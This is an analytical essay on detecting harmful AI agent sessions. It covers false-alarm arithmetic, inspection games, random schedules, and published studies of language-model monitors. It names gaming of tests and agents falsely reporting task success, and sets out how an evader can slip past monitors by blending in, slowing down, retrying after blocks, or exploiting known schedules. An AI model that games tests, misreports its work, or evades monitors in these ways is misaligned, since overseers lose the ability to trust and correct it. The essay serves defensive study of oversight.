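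A second monitor also has to do better than a stricter threshold on the first, which can also reduce false alarms. Raghav compared the two, with thresholds set so that false alarms would halt at most one in twenty leak-free episodes. The detector alone caught 10 of 38 leaks, and the best pairing with a second detector that read the same conversation caught 9. The pairing gave no sign of an advantage, though the numbers are small and Raghav set the thresholds on the same episodes he used for testing. He recommends passing alarms to a reviewer with different information, such as a person, a stronger model or a check on the drafted reply.

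The company could instead investigate whenever either monitor raises an alarm. If the monitors' errors are independent, detection rises to 99%, but false alarms nearly double to about 19,900 a day. This makes sense only where a miss would be extremely harmful and an alarm takes very little effort to check.

### Repeated attempts and many evaders

If a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each attempt at evasion, and attempts are independent, it has about a 97% chance of catching at least one of five (1 − 0.5⁵). Even a mediocre monitor is therefore likely to catch an evader that needs many risky steps to reach its goal.

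The assumption of independence matters here too, since a monitor that missed an attempt because it did not recognise that kind of harm will probably miss another attempt of the same kind. Anthropic's monitoring, for example, missed the same 20 simulated attacks in every trial.

What the company does after an alarm also matters. If the monitor catches half of an evader's actions and the evader needs only one to go unnoticed, removing the evader the first time it is caught leaves it a 50% chance of success, all on its first attempt. If the company instead blocks each action the monitor catches but lets the evader carry on, the evader has a 97% chance of getting at least one of five attempts through.

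With many separate evaders, even a very good monitor will probably miss at least one. If a monitor has a 99% chance of catching each of 100 evaders, and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 37% chance of catching them all (0.99¹⁰⁰). To have a 95% chance of catching all 100, it would need to catch each one about 99.95% of the time. On the imagined fleet, a 90% detection rate means missing one harmful session a day on average, or 365 a year. A company can tolerate this if each missed session loses only a few files, but not if a single session can lose the whole customer database.

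### Grouping alarms by machine

One reply to Axelsson is that his result depends on the unit he counts, as he acknowledged. He chose ten records per event for convenience, and he thought that different detectors and intrusions would need different units.

If the monitor on the imagined fleet gives one verdict per machine per day, it makes 10,000 judgements instead of a million. If the 10 harmful sessions are on different machines, the base rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. With 90% detection, half of the alarms are genuine if the false alarm rate is about 9 in 10,000 machines, which sounds much easier to achieve than 9 in a million sessions.

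Much of this improvement disappears if the monitor flags every machine that has at least one flagged session. With a 1% false alarm rate per session and 100 independent sessions per machine, about 63% of harmless machines would be flagged every day. The team would have about 6,300 machines to investigate instead of 10,000 sessions. Grouping helps much more when false alarms cluster. If they all came from 100 machines running the same unusual program, the team could investigate the program once and dismiss all the alarms. Grouping also helps when the monitor can combine signs from several sessions that would mean little separately.

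### Cheap screening before costly review

Letting a fast monitor choose what a slower one reads is the usual way to save computing, and it can also reduce false alarms. Claude Code does this in its "auto mode", which checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a language model first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real examples, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

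With this screening, the model reasons at length about fewer than one in ten harmless actions, but the base-rate problem remains. If these error rates applied to each of the fleet's sessions, the first stage would flag about 85,000 harmless sessions a day, and the second would still raise false alarms on 4,000 of them. To reduce that to nine, the second stage could wrongly confirm no more than about one in 9,400 of the harmless sessions it reviewed, which would be the ones that look most suspicious.

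Checking only the cases that have a feature the attack needs can work better. *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector for emails meant to trick employees of a US national laboratory into entering their passwords on a fake website. The laboratory had about 370 million emails from nearly four years and fewer than 10 known attacks, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have meant 370,000 false alarms. Such an attack succeeds only if someone clicks a link, which narrowed the search to the roughly 2 million emails containing a link that someone had clicked. The detector ranked suspicious emails instead of judging each one against a fixed standard, and it raised fewer than 10 alerts a day. It found 17 attacks, including two successful ones that the laboratory had not known about, and missed one known attack.

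This result is a good reason not to insist that half of all alarms be genuine. At 10 alerts a day, there would have been about 14,000 over the whole period, so perhaps one in 800 was genuine. Yet Ho and colleagues report that an analyst could check a month's alerts in under 15 minutes, or about three seconds each at that volume. An analyst can often dismiss a suspicious email at a glance, but a 200-step agent session may take much longer. At ten minutes per session, checking the 100 alarms a day in the fleet example would take almost 17 hours.

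### Waiting for repeated alarms

Another option is to wait before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies how long to wait. Acting at once disturbs many innocent users, while waiting gives a real intruder more time. The paper derives the best waiting time mathematically, but that policy is hard to use in many situations, so the paper also proposes a simpler, short-sighted one. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than several common rules, including "*m*-strike" policies, which act only after a set number of alarms.

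Waiting for several flagged sessions before investigating a machine works well when harm repeats on the same machine. Suppose all 10 of the fleet's harmful sessions happen on one machine, and the team investigates only machines with at least six flagged sessions in a day. If errors are independent and occur at the original 1% rate, about five harmless machines reach that threshold by chance, and the harmful machine almost certainly reaches it too. The team then investigates about six machines a day, one of which is harmful.

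If the 10 harmful sessions are instead spread over 10 machines, each of those machines has only a 0.3% chance of reaching six alarms, so the rule that worked almost perfectly would catch practically none of them. Lowering the threshold to three alarms would not solve this, because the team would then have to check about 800 harmless machines a day. Counting alarms by account or by the service contacted might reveal a connection between the 10 machines, but only if one exists and the telemetry records it.

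### Mild automatic responses

All of these methods try to reduce the number of false alarms that reach people. A company can also make each false alarm cheaper by having software respond automatically and gently. Suppose the software ends the session at every alarm, and each wrongly ended session costs $50 in lost work. At a 1% false alarm rate, the company loses $500,000 a day to stop nine harmful sessions, which is worthwhile only if each would have done more than about $56,000 of damage. If the software instead blocks one action and lets the agent try another way, and each wrong block costs five cents, the break-even point falls to about $56 of damage per harmful session.

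Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, built an early system of this kind. They argued that false alarms cannot be eliminated because new legitimate activity keeps appearing on computers. Their system compares each program's requests to the operating system with the program's usual patterns. It then slows the program according to how many of its last 128 requests were unusual, doubling the delay for each additional one. One or two unusual requests cause a delay that users rarely notice, while ten multiply the basic delay by about a thousand, which can stop the program. Counting recent unusual requests suits attacks because, in the cases Somayaji and Forrest had studied, those requests came close together. Delays considerably hindered the three attacks they tried, and the system stopped all three when it could also prevent a suspicious program from starting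 another program.

Claude Code's auto mode follows a similar principle. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic writes that this makes false alarms "survivable", since the agent usually has to retry only once. At Gusto, one of its customers, about 10% of sessions include a block. At that rate, the imagined fleet would have 100,000 such sessions a day. No team could review that many, but the agents can deal with most of them themselves.

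However, a mild response gives an evader more chances. If an agent kept trying dangerous actions, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting past the monitor, it would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through before three blocks in a row brought in a person. Most of the agents behind Anthropic's 17% figure were trying to do what the user wanted and had gone too far, so they had no reason to keep testing the monitor. A company that expects deliberate evasion would need to bring in a person sooner, at least for irreversible actions, and its staff would have more false alarms to check.

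## What happens when the watched system adapts

The detection rate describes how the monitor did on one set of harmful cases, though the calculations so far treat it as a fixed property of the monitor. An evader that learns or guesses what sets off the alarm will choose different actions, and the old rate will then be a poor estimate of how often the monitor will catch it. The rate can also become unreliable without any intent to evade, when training changes what a monitor can read in a model's transcripts.

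### A spam filter and its opponent

Developers of email filters faced this problem early. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, proposed what they believed was the first systematic way to deal with it. Detectors of all kinds lose accuracy as ordinary activity changes, and developers can often fix this by retraining them on newer data. Retraining is not enough against an opponent. Ordinary activity changes regardless of the detector, but spammers change their messages in response to the filter, and they can do so again each time it is retrained.

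Dalvi and colleagues treat this as a game between a spammer and the designer of a spam filter. The spammer gains something from each message that gets through and loses something with each alteration. The spammer looks for the alterations that will get a message past the filter with the smallest loss, and leaves the message alone if that loss would exceed the gain. The designer anticipates this and builds a new filter. For each message that arrives, the new filter works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into it. It adds up their probabilities and weighs the total against the probability that a legitimate sender wrote the message.

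The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam from a linguistics mailing list. The table gives the results for one kind of alteration.

| Filter | Spam | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Altered | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipates the spammer | Altered | 93 | 0 |

The ordinary filter's detection rate fell from 80% to zero, while its false alarm rate stayed the same because the spammer could not alter other people's mail. People who receive spam notice when a filter fails, but a company that sees fewer alarms from its monitor may not know whether evaders have given up or learned to avoid it.

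The recovery in the last row depends on generous assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, and the new filter is built on the correct assumption that the spammer is still trying to beat the old one. With a different kind of alteration, the new filter still missed 164 spam messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter. When the researchers let the two sides keep responding to each other, the new filter's performance kept alternating between two levels, though it beat an ordinary filter in every round. Even so, Dalvi and colleagues expected that such filters would always need regular human intervention.

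### The detection rate that deters

A monitor can also prevent harm by making it not worth the risk. The mathematics comes from arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) studied how an inspector should use a fixed number of inspections, for example to check items from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban, when the inspected side could tamper with whatever was being sampled. Later researchers applied such "inspection games" to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) survey the field in *Inspection games* and present these games as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. The extension is needed because ordinary statistical tests assume that nobody is choosing the data in order to pass.

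In the simplest version, an evader gains *b* if nobody notices its violation (*b* here means benefit, not base rate) and loses *p* if the monitor catches it. Behaving well earns zero. If the detection rate is *d*, a violation is worth (1 − *d*)*b* − *dp* on average. This is above zero unless

*d* ≥ *b* / (*b* + *p*)

If an evader would gain 1 by escaping detection and lose 4 if caught, constant inspection needs a detection rate of at least 20% to deter it, and at exactly 20% the evader is indifferent. A monitor that misses most violations can therefore prevent them if the evader has much more to lose than to gain. If the evader would lose only as much as it would gain, the monitor needs to catch half of violations. If the evader has nothing to lose (*p* = 0), the required rate is 100%, which no real monitor reaches.

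The formula assumes an evader that knows the detection rate and weighs the outcomes. Nobody has a reliable way to measure *b* or *p* for an AI agent. An agent that causes damage by mistake isn't weighing outcomes, so the threat of a penalty won't deter it. If an outsider has hijacked the agent, the losses that matter are the outsider's, which may be close to zero if starting another agent is easy.

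False alarms weaken deterrence because they penalise good behaviour too. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) accounts for this penalty. If each false alarm imposes a penalty *c* on a well-behaved system, and the false alarm rate is *f*, the required detection rate rises to (*b* + *cf*)/(*b* + *p*). With a gain *b* of 1, a loss *p* of 4, a penalty *c* of 2 and a false alarm rate *f* of 10%, it rises from 20% to 24%. The effect is tiny at the very low false alarm rates that a large fleet needs.

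False alarms also burden the inspector, which is a more serious difficulty. If every system behaves well, every alarm is false, so the inspector is tempted to stop inspecting. Once it stops, violations become worthwhile again. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can escape this cycle by credibly announcing that it will always inspect and how strictly. To do this, a company would have to keep its monitor running through long periods without finding a violation.

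### When a detector makes things worse

Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, used a similar game to ask what an intrusion detection system is worth to a company. In their model, some users will hack the company if they expect to gain from it. Staff can investigate any user, but each investigation costs money, and the detector's alarms help them decide whom to investigate. The fuller version, *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (2005), concludes that the detector benefits the company only if its detection rate is above a critical value. If investigators always recognise an intrusion when they look, the critical value is the same *b*/(*b* + *p*) as before.

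A detector below the critical value is worse than having no detector. Suppose, for example, that an intrusion does $20,000 of damage, and an investigation costs $100 and recovers half of the damage. Staff then find it worth investigating a user if the chance of an intrusion is at least 1%. Without a detector, the share of users who intrude settles at 1% in the model. If it were lower, staff would stop investigating and hacking would become worthwhile, and if it were higher, staff would investigate everyone, which would deter hacking.

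Now the company installs a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate.

| Situation | Users who intrude | Expected loss per user |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1% | $200 |
| Detector, critical rate below 80% | 0.13% | $25 |
| Detector, critical rate of 90% | 4.3% | $535 |

In the second row, staff can deter hackers by investigating some of the alarms and ignoring users who don't trigger one. Intrusions fall until only 1% of alarms come from real intrusions. A hacker is as likely to be caught as without the detector, but far fewer users try to hack. The 2005 paper therefore attributes the detector's value to deterrence rather than to better detection.

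In the third row, hackers have so little to lose that they would carry on even if staff investigated every alarm. Staff can stop them only by also investigating users who set off no alarm. But a user who sets off no alarm is less likely to be an intruder, so staff have no reason to investigate those users until intrusions become much more common. When a user without an alarm has a 1% chance of being an intruder, 4.3% of all users are intruding, assuming at least that many are willing to.

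The company can avoid this outcome by loosening the detector's threshold to catch more intrusions, but this also causes more false alarms. The 2005 paper shows that a detector configured optimally for the hackers a company faces never leaves it worse off than having no detector. These results are theoretical and assume that hackers and staff know each other's costs and respond perfectly. The risk that people stop looking when a monitor raises few alarms doesn't depend on those assumptions, though.

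### Random and fixed schedules

A company that cannot afford to have its best monitor read everything must choose what the monitor reads and when. Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* describes Dresher's problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector can work only some nights, and the smuggler knows how many and learns of each inspection as it happens. If the smuggler must make one trip in ten nights, an inspector who works three nights chosen at random has a 30% chance of catching the smuggler, but no chance if the inspector follows a timetable the smuggler knows.

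The best schedule is slightly different if the smuggler can also stay at home. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a game that includes the case of two nights and one inspection. Suppose the smuggler gains 1 from a successful trip and loses 1 if caught. Under a fixed timetable, the smuggler travels on the other night and is certain to gain 1. To limit the smuggler's expected gain, the inspector should inspect on the first night with probability one third and otherwise on the second.

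- If the smuggler travels on the first night, it succeeds with probability two thirds and fails with probability one third, for an average gain of one third.
- If it waits, there is a one-third chance that the inspector has already used the inspection, which leaves the second night free. The average gain is again one third.

Random timing therefore cuts the smuggler's expected gain by two thirds without any extra inspections. The inspector favours the second night because an inspection deters the smuggler only until it is used.

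Two of von Stengel's other results are useful for monitoring. If the game ends when the inspector catches a violation and the penalty is proportional to the gain at stake, the best schedule does not depend on how many violations the evader plans or has already got away with. The inspector can therefore follow it without knowing what it has missed. He also shows that if the inspector publicly commits to the random schedule, the evader behaves legally as long as any inspections remain. It therefore makes sense to publish the odds of an inspection and keep the draws secret.

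A monitor that draws sessions at random every day never runs out of inspections. If it catches 80% of the harmful sessions it reads, it must read a random quarter of all sessions to reach the 20% detection rate in the earlier example. It can also sample some kinds of sessions more than others. Avenhaus reports that inspectors should put more effort where violations are more profitable, and that violations will concentrate there too. A company would therefore read a larger share of the sessions that can reach its customer database.

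Random checks may not be random to an evader. Avenhaus discusses ticket checks on Munich's public transport, using a model in which the best chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With an invented fare of €3 and fine of €60, inspectors would check one passenger in 20. The model predicts that fines will then exactly cover the cost of the checks. Munich's figures roughly matched the formula, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could check them. The detection rate was probably lower for the people the checks were meant to catch than for the average passenger.

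In Dresher's game, the inspector has to be present at the time of a violation to catch it. When violations leave lasting traces, an inspection on a known date can also work. Avenhaus also models a year that ends with an inspection certain to find any violation, in which an evader gains more the longer a violation goes undetected. Adding an inspection halfway through the year, if it finds every violation so far, cuts the longest possible undetected period from 12 months to six and halves the penalty needed for deterrence. If the added inspection finds only half of violations, the best time for it is four months into the year, and the necessary penalty falls by only a third.

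Complete logs that the evader cannot alter have a similar effect, because a later check can then find a violation that would otherwise leave no trace. But that check may come too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a "critical time" within which an inspector must detect a violation to meet the agreement's objectives. For an agent that can copy a customer database, the critical time may be only a few minutes.

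### How closely harm can resemble ordinary work

Against an evader with nothing to lose, the monitor has to recognise the harm itself. How well any monitor can do this depends on how much the records of harmful sessions differ from those of harmless ones. Statisticians measure this difference by the total variation distance (TV). It is the largest gap, across all possible patterns in the records, between how often a pattern occurs in harmful sessions and how often it occurs in harmless ones. TV is 0 if the two kinds of session look exactly alike, as with the behavioural twins described earlier, and 1 if they never produce the same records.

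For any monitor whatsoever,

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV

The gap between a monitor's detection rate and its false alarm rate cannot exceed the largest gap between how often any one pattern in the records occurs in harmful sessions and how often it occurs in harmless ones. This is because setting off the alarm is itself a pattern, which occurs in harmful sessions at the detection rate and in harmless sessions at the false alarm rate. A monitor reaches this limit if it raises an alarm whenever the records are more probable in a harmful session than in a harmless one. But this requires knowing both probabilities, and the evader chooses the one for harmful sessions.

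For half of its alarms to be genuine, the imagined fleet needs a false alarm rate of 9 in a million. At that rate, the detection rate can barely exceed the total variation distance. If an evader reduces this distance to 0.1, even the best possible monitor will catch at most about one in ten harmful sessions.

This limit was central to a 2023 debate about whether anyone can reliably detect AI-written text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) proved that a detector's AUROC cannot exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of AI and human text. At a distance of 0.2, even the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most 0.68. Catching 90% of AI text with a false alarm rate of 1% requires a distance of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that better language models will imitate people more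 closely, shrinking the distance and making detection less reliable.

The theorem applies to any two sources of data, including harmful and harmless agent sessions. The prediction that the distance will shrink is less certain. Sadasivan and colleagues tested it on a toy language, for which they could calculate the distance exactly. They also estimated the distance for versions of GPT-2, an early language model. In both cases, larger models came closer to the text they imitated. The researchers conceded that estimating the true distance for real text from a limited number of samples is extremely difficult.

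Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the theorem but replied that detectors often have more than one sample. For example, someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect many of its posts. As long as the human and AI sources are not identical, the distance between collections of their samples approaches 1 as the collections grow, and the best detector becomes almost perfect. In their analysis, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between single samples, so halving that distance quadruples the number.

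Suppose a certain kind of step appears in 45% of harmless sessions and 55% of an evader's sessions, and nothing else differs. The distance between the two kinds of session is 0.1, and a monitor can learn almost nothing from a single session. If the sessions are independent, a monitor that counts the step needs about 320 sessions from the same agent to reach a 90% detection rate with a 1% false alarm rate. For a false alarm rate of 9 in a million, it needs about 770.

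Both sides of the debate are right about different cases. A teacher with one essay cannot collect hundreds more, and a company that loses its customer database in one session gains little from examining the next 319 sessions. Collecting samples, like waiting for repeated alarms, works only if the monitor can tell which sessions come from the same source. Even then, deliberate disguise can make detection difficult, according to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023).

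### What blending in costs the evader

An evader can reduce the distance only by behaving more like a harmless system, which limits what it can achieve. Dalvi and colleagues observe that a spammer will not alter a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. Some goals are very hard to disguise. If a goal requires exporting the whole customer database, and only one harmless session in 10,000 does that, the distance is at least 0.9999 for any monitor that can see exports.

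The company controls part of this distance because it decides what its ordinary agents do. If many harmless agents regularly export the database, an evader can do the same without standing out. If the company lets only a few agents export it, an export becomes strong evidence of harm. Narrower and more uniform work therefore makes detection easier with the same monitor, but the agents lose some of the flexibility that made them useful.

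Blending in also slows the evader down. In the example with 45% and 55%, the evader takes an extra step in one session in ten, so it completes about 32 extra steps in the 320 sessions the monitor needs. If it halves its pace to one session in twenty, the monitor needs about 1,300 sessions to reach the same accuracy, and the evader completes about 65 extra steps in that time. That is twice as many, but at 100 sessions a day they take 13 days instead of three.

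An evader with unlimited time could therefore do a great deal of harm at a very low rate, but the company can limit that time. If it replaces each agent with a clean copy every week, and the evader cannot carry anything over, an evader that needs 13 days never finishes. A thorough inspection at fixed intervals has the same effect if it can find traces that daily monitoring missed. Neither measure helps much against harm that takes only a few minutes, because the monitor has to recognise a single action as it happens.

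## Experiments in which AI systems judge other AI systems

Researchers can measure how well a language model recognises harm by giving it transcripts with known correct labels, asking it to judge each one, and counting its errors. In most published tests the models do better than guessing, but their false alarm rates are thousands of times too high for the imagined fleet.

### Twenty-two models as monitors

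*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair contains a harmful and a harmless response to the same task. Some of the harmful responses are safety violations, such as insecure code or help with a dangerous request. Others show sycophancy, where a model drops a correct answer because a hint in the prompt suggests a wrong one. The rest show specification gaming, where a model appears to succeed by exploiting a loophole, for example by writing a program that returns the answers its tests expect.

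Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, though the correlation was moderate (−0.54). Yang and colleagues also tried different instructions. In one version the monitor gave only a verdict, and in another it also had to quote the passages that showed misbehaviour. The table gives results for four of the monitors.

| Monitor | Detection rate, verdict only | False alarm rate, verdict only | Detection rate, with quotes | False alarm rate, with quotes |
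|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 32% | 75% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 41% | 87% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 36% | 93% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 39% | 80% | 36% |

Requiring monitors to quote evidence raised the detection rate of all four, but it raised the false alarm rate of three of them by more. The fourth, Qwen3-14B, improved on both measures. An alarm from Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by 2.4 when the model gave only a verdict (a detection rate of 85% divided by a false alarm rate of 36%), and by 1.6 when it had to quote evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that the requirement leads monitors to read too much into passages that are easy to quote.

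At a false alarm rate of 36%, the imagined fleet would have 360,000 false alarms a day. The real number would probably be much lower, because most sessions on a company's machines are more routine than the exchanges in the benchmark. The benchmark's harmless responses answer the same requests as its harmful ones, and many of those requests are dangerous or misleading.

Proprietary models generally did better than open ones, which matters to a company that does not want to send its transcripts to an outside provider. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed few harmful cases, while most of the open models missed a large share. But this partly compares large models with small ones, since the open group included Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters. One of the larger open models, GPT-oss-120b, had one of the lowest false alarm rates in the test. Yang and colleagues concentrated on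 models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, so the results are weak evidence of what the most expensive models of the time could do.

### What training added

A company could also train a small open model as a monitor. Yang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using up to 153,581 labelled examples. After training on safety violations in code, the model caught nearly all such violations in the test, up from 41%, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. The model trained on sycophancy in question answering missed little misbehaviour of any kind, but it wrongly flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses.

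After training on all the examples together, the model raised fewer false alarms and caught more safety violations, but it missed 70% of specification gaming of kinds it had not seen, up from 49% before any training.

Before training, a larger model, Qwen3-8B, flagged 57% of specification gaming in code and 47% of the harmless counterparts, so it could barely tell them apart. After training on safety violations in code, it flagged 10% and 1%. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure to generalise, which it is for anyone who wants to catch most gaming. But the gap between the two rates narrowed only from 10 percentage points to 9. Training seems to have greatly raised the model's threshold for flagging a case without making it much worse at telling the two kinds apart. Where harm is rare, the trained version may be more useful, because a flag from it raises the odds that a case is misbehaviour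 by a factor of about ten, compared with 1.2 for the original.

### Agents that wrongly claim success

An airline's AI agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success. It is hard to notice because the agent reports no error and the customer leaves satisfied.

Advani collected 9,876 runs of customer-service agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks whether the simulated company's database ends up in the right state. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those their closing message claimed success. Using several sets of instructions, five language models judged whether the agent had completed its task. The best reached an AUROC of 0.64 at separating false successes from real ones. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents did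 not have, did not help; the best AUROC was then 0.63.

Much simpler programs scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. They count words and pairs of words in a transcript, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn from labelled runs which words and pairs are associated with false success.

Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident language for evidence. Among failed runs, they rated those that ended in a confident claim as much more likely to be complete than those in which the agent admitted failure. Removing the closing message raised the best judge's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the message was only part of the problem.

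The simple programs had also learned from thousands of runs labelled with the right answer, while the judges had seen none. A neural network with 184 million parameters, trained on the same labelled runs, did about as well as the word counters. This suggests that the programs' advantage came from training on known outcomes rather than from their simplicity. Advani did not test a large language model trained in the same way, which might have done better still.

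The gap was wider on the second benchmark, AppWorld, but it means less than it seems to. AppWorld's agents use simulated apps, such as email, payments and music. The trained classifiers read only the sequence of calls that an agent made to the apps and reached an AUROC of 0.95, while the best judge reached only 0.54. One sign of false success was a long series of calls that read data without changing anything, followed by a claim to have finished.

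But the agent had failed in every run of that test. It claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always no. A perfect judge would have given both halves the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. The classifiers, however, had learned to separate the two halves. More worryingly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37, which is well below 0.5 and means it rated the false successes as more complete than the admitted failures.

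Another of Advani's comparisons needs correcting. When each could flag only 10% of the tau2-bench runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the published precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. When nearly half of all runs are false successes, a judge that flags one run in ten cannot find much more than a fifth of them, even if every flag is correct. The AUROCs are a safer comparison because they do not depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier's is still clearly higher on tau2-bench.

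### What a simple classifier needs

A classifier of this kind needs labelled examples of the kind of work it will monitor. When Advani trained one on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. Changing the agent mattered less, and classifiers tested on a model family absent from their training data still averaged about 0.9 on tau2-bench. However, one trained on runs from 2024 models reached only 0.73 on runs from newer models.

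A company whose agents handle many refunds can produce such examples by checking a sample of refunds in its own database. It can't do the same for sabotage, because the imagined fleet has only 10 harmful sessions a day among a million, and nobody has labelled them.

The classifier is also fast. It takes about 1.2 milliseconds per run, so one processor could check the fleet's million daily sessions in 20 minutes. A judge takes about four seconds per run, so checking the same sessions one after another would take 46 days. That makes the classifier a good candidate for the first stage of screening, but not for the only stage. At the setting that found 72% of false successes, half of its alarms were false. This is a false alarm rate of about 5%, which would mean 54,000 false alarms a day on the fleet. Adding the judge's score to the classifier's improved the AUROC only from 0.83 to 0.86.

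Neither classifiers nor judges would be safe against an agent trying to evade detection. In a preliminary test, rewording agents' messages reversed each tool's verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

False success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the study's airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check what had happened. This may be the study's most promising result, though it involves no monitor. Advani warns that it comes from a single domain with 15 cases, so something else about the telecom tasks could explain it. Even so, checking the database directly would avoid the main weakness of every judge in the study, which is that it has only the transcript.

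### Stronger evaders and weaker monitors

The theorems about weak filters show that some models can defeat any fast filter, but they don't show how much worse detection gets in practice when the watched system is more capable than its monitor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having language models play games against each other. In each game, a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard", which tries to stop or catch it.

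- **Mafia:** Five Guards try to work out which player is secretly the Houdini before it eliminates them.
- **Debate:** Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard picks one.
- **Backdoor Code:** The Houdini hides a fault in a working program, and the Guard inspects the code.
- **Wargames:** The Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates and decides who won.

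Engels and colleagues scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Houdini's rating is *D* points above the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

The Guard's chance of winning is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when the Guard is 200 points behind and 9% when it is 400 behind. Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. The researchers compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A 400-point lead on Chatbot Arena means voters prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

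In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, both roles improved with general ability, but Guards improved faster. Houdinis improved faster than Guards only in Backdoor Code, where stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked but were no better at hiding it.

The paper's headline figures are much less encouraging. With a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

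Engels and colleagues calculated these rates rather than observing them in play. The rates are for "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one, until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two steps at 80% each would give 64%. The researchers took the chance of success at each step from lines fitted to the ratings, then chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success. A single step was one of the options, so on the same assumptions, a monitor that watches a much stronger system directly could do no better than these rates.

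These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions, however. In the Backdoor Code games that the models played, even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than half the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10% estimate probably depends a good deal on extrapolating the fitted lines. The low figure for Wargames seems to show mainly that the game is hard for Guards. Stronger Houdinis were hardly better at escaping, so the same Guard would presumably do almost as badly against an opponent of its own general ability.

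The effect of a capability gap depends heavily on the task, and this finding seems more likely to carry over to real monitoring. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the Houdini does. A company could do this by giving the monitor records that the agent cannot see or change.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

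A company can avoid the gap in ability by using a monitor as capable as the agent, perhaps even the same model, but the two may then make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens.

Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree a lot anyway. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right or both wrong on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An older measure called error consistency asks how much of the remaining 18% they also agree on. If they agree on 91% of cases in total, their score is

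(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A score of 0 means two models' errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same cases. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for whether two models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

Even a low error consistency score can add many false alarms in a large fleet. If two monitors each have a 1% false alarm rate and the company investigates only the sessions that both flag, it would get 100 false alarms a day with independent errors, but about 1,090 with an error consistency of 0.1 on harmless sessions.

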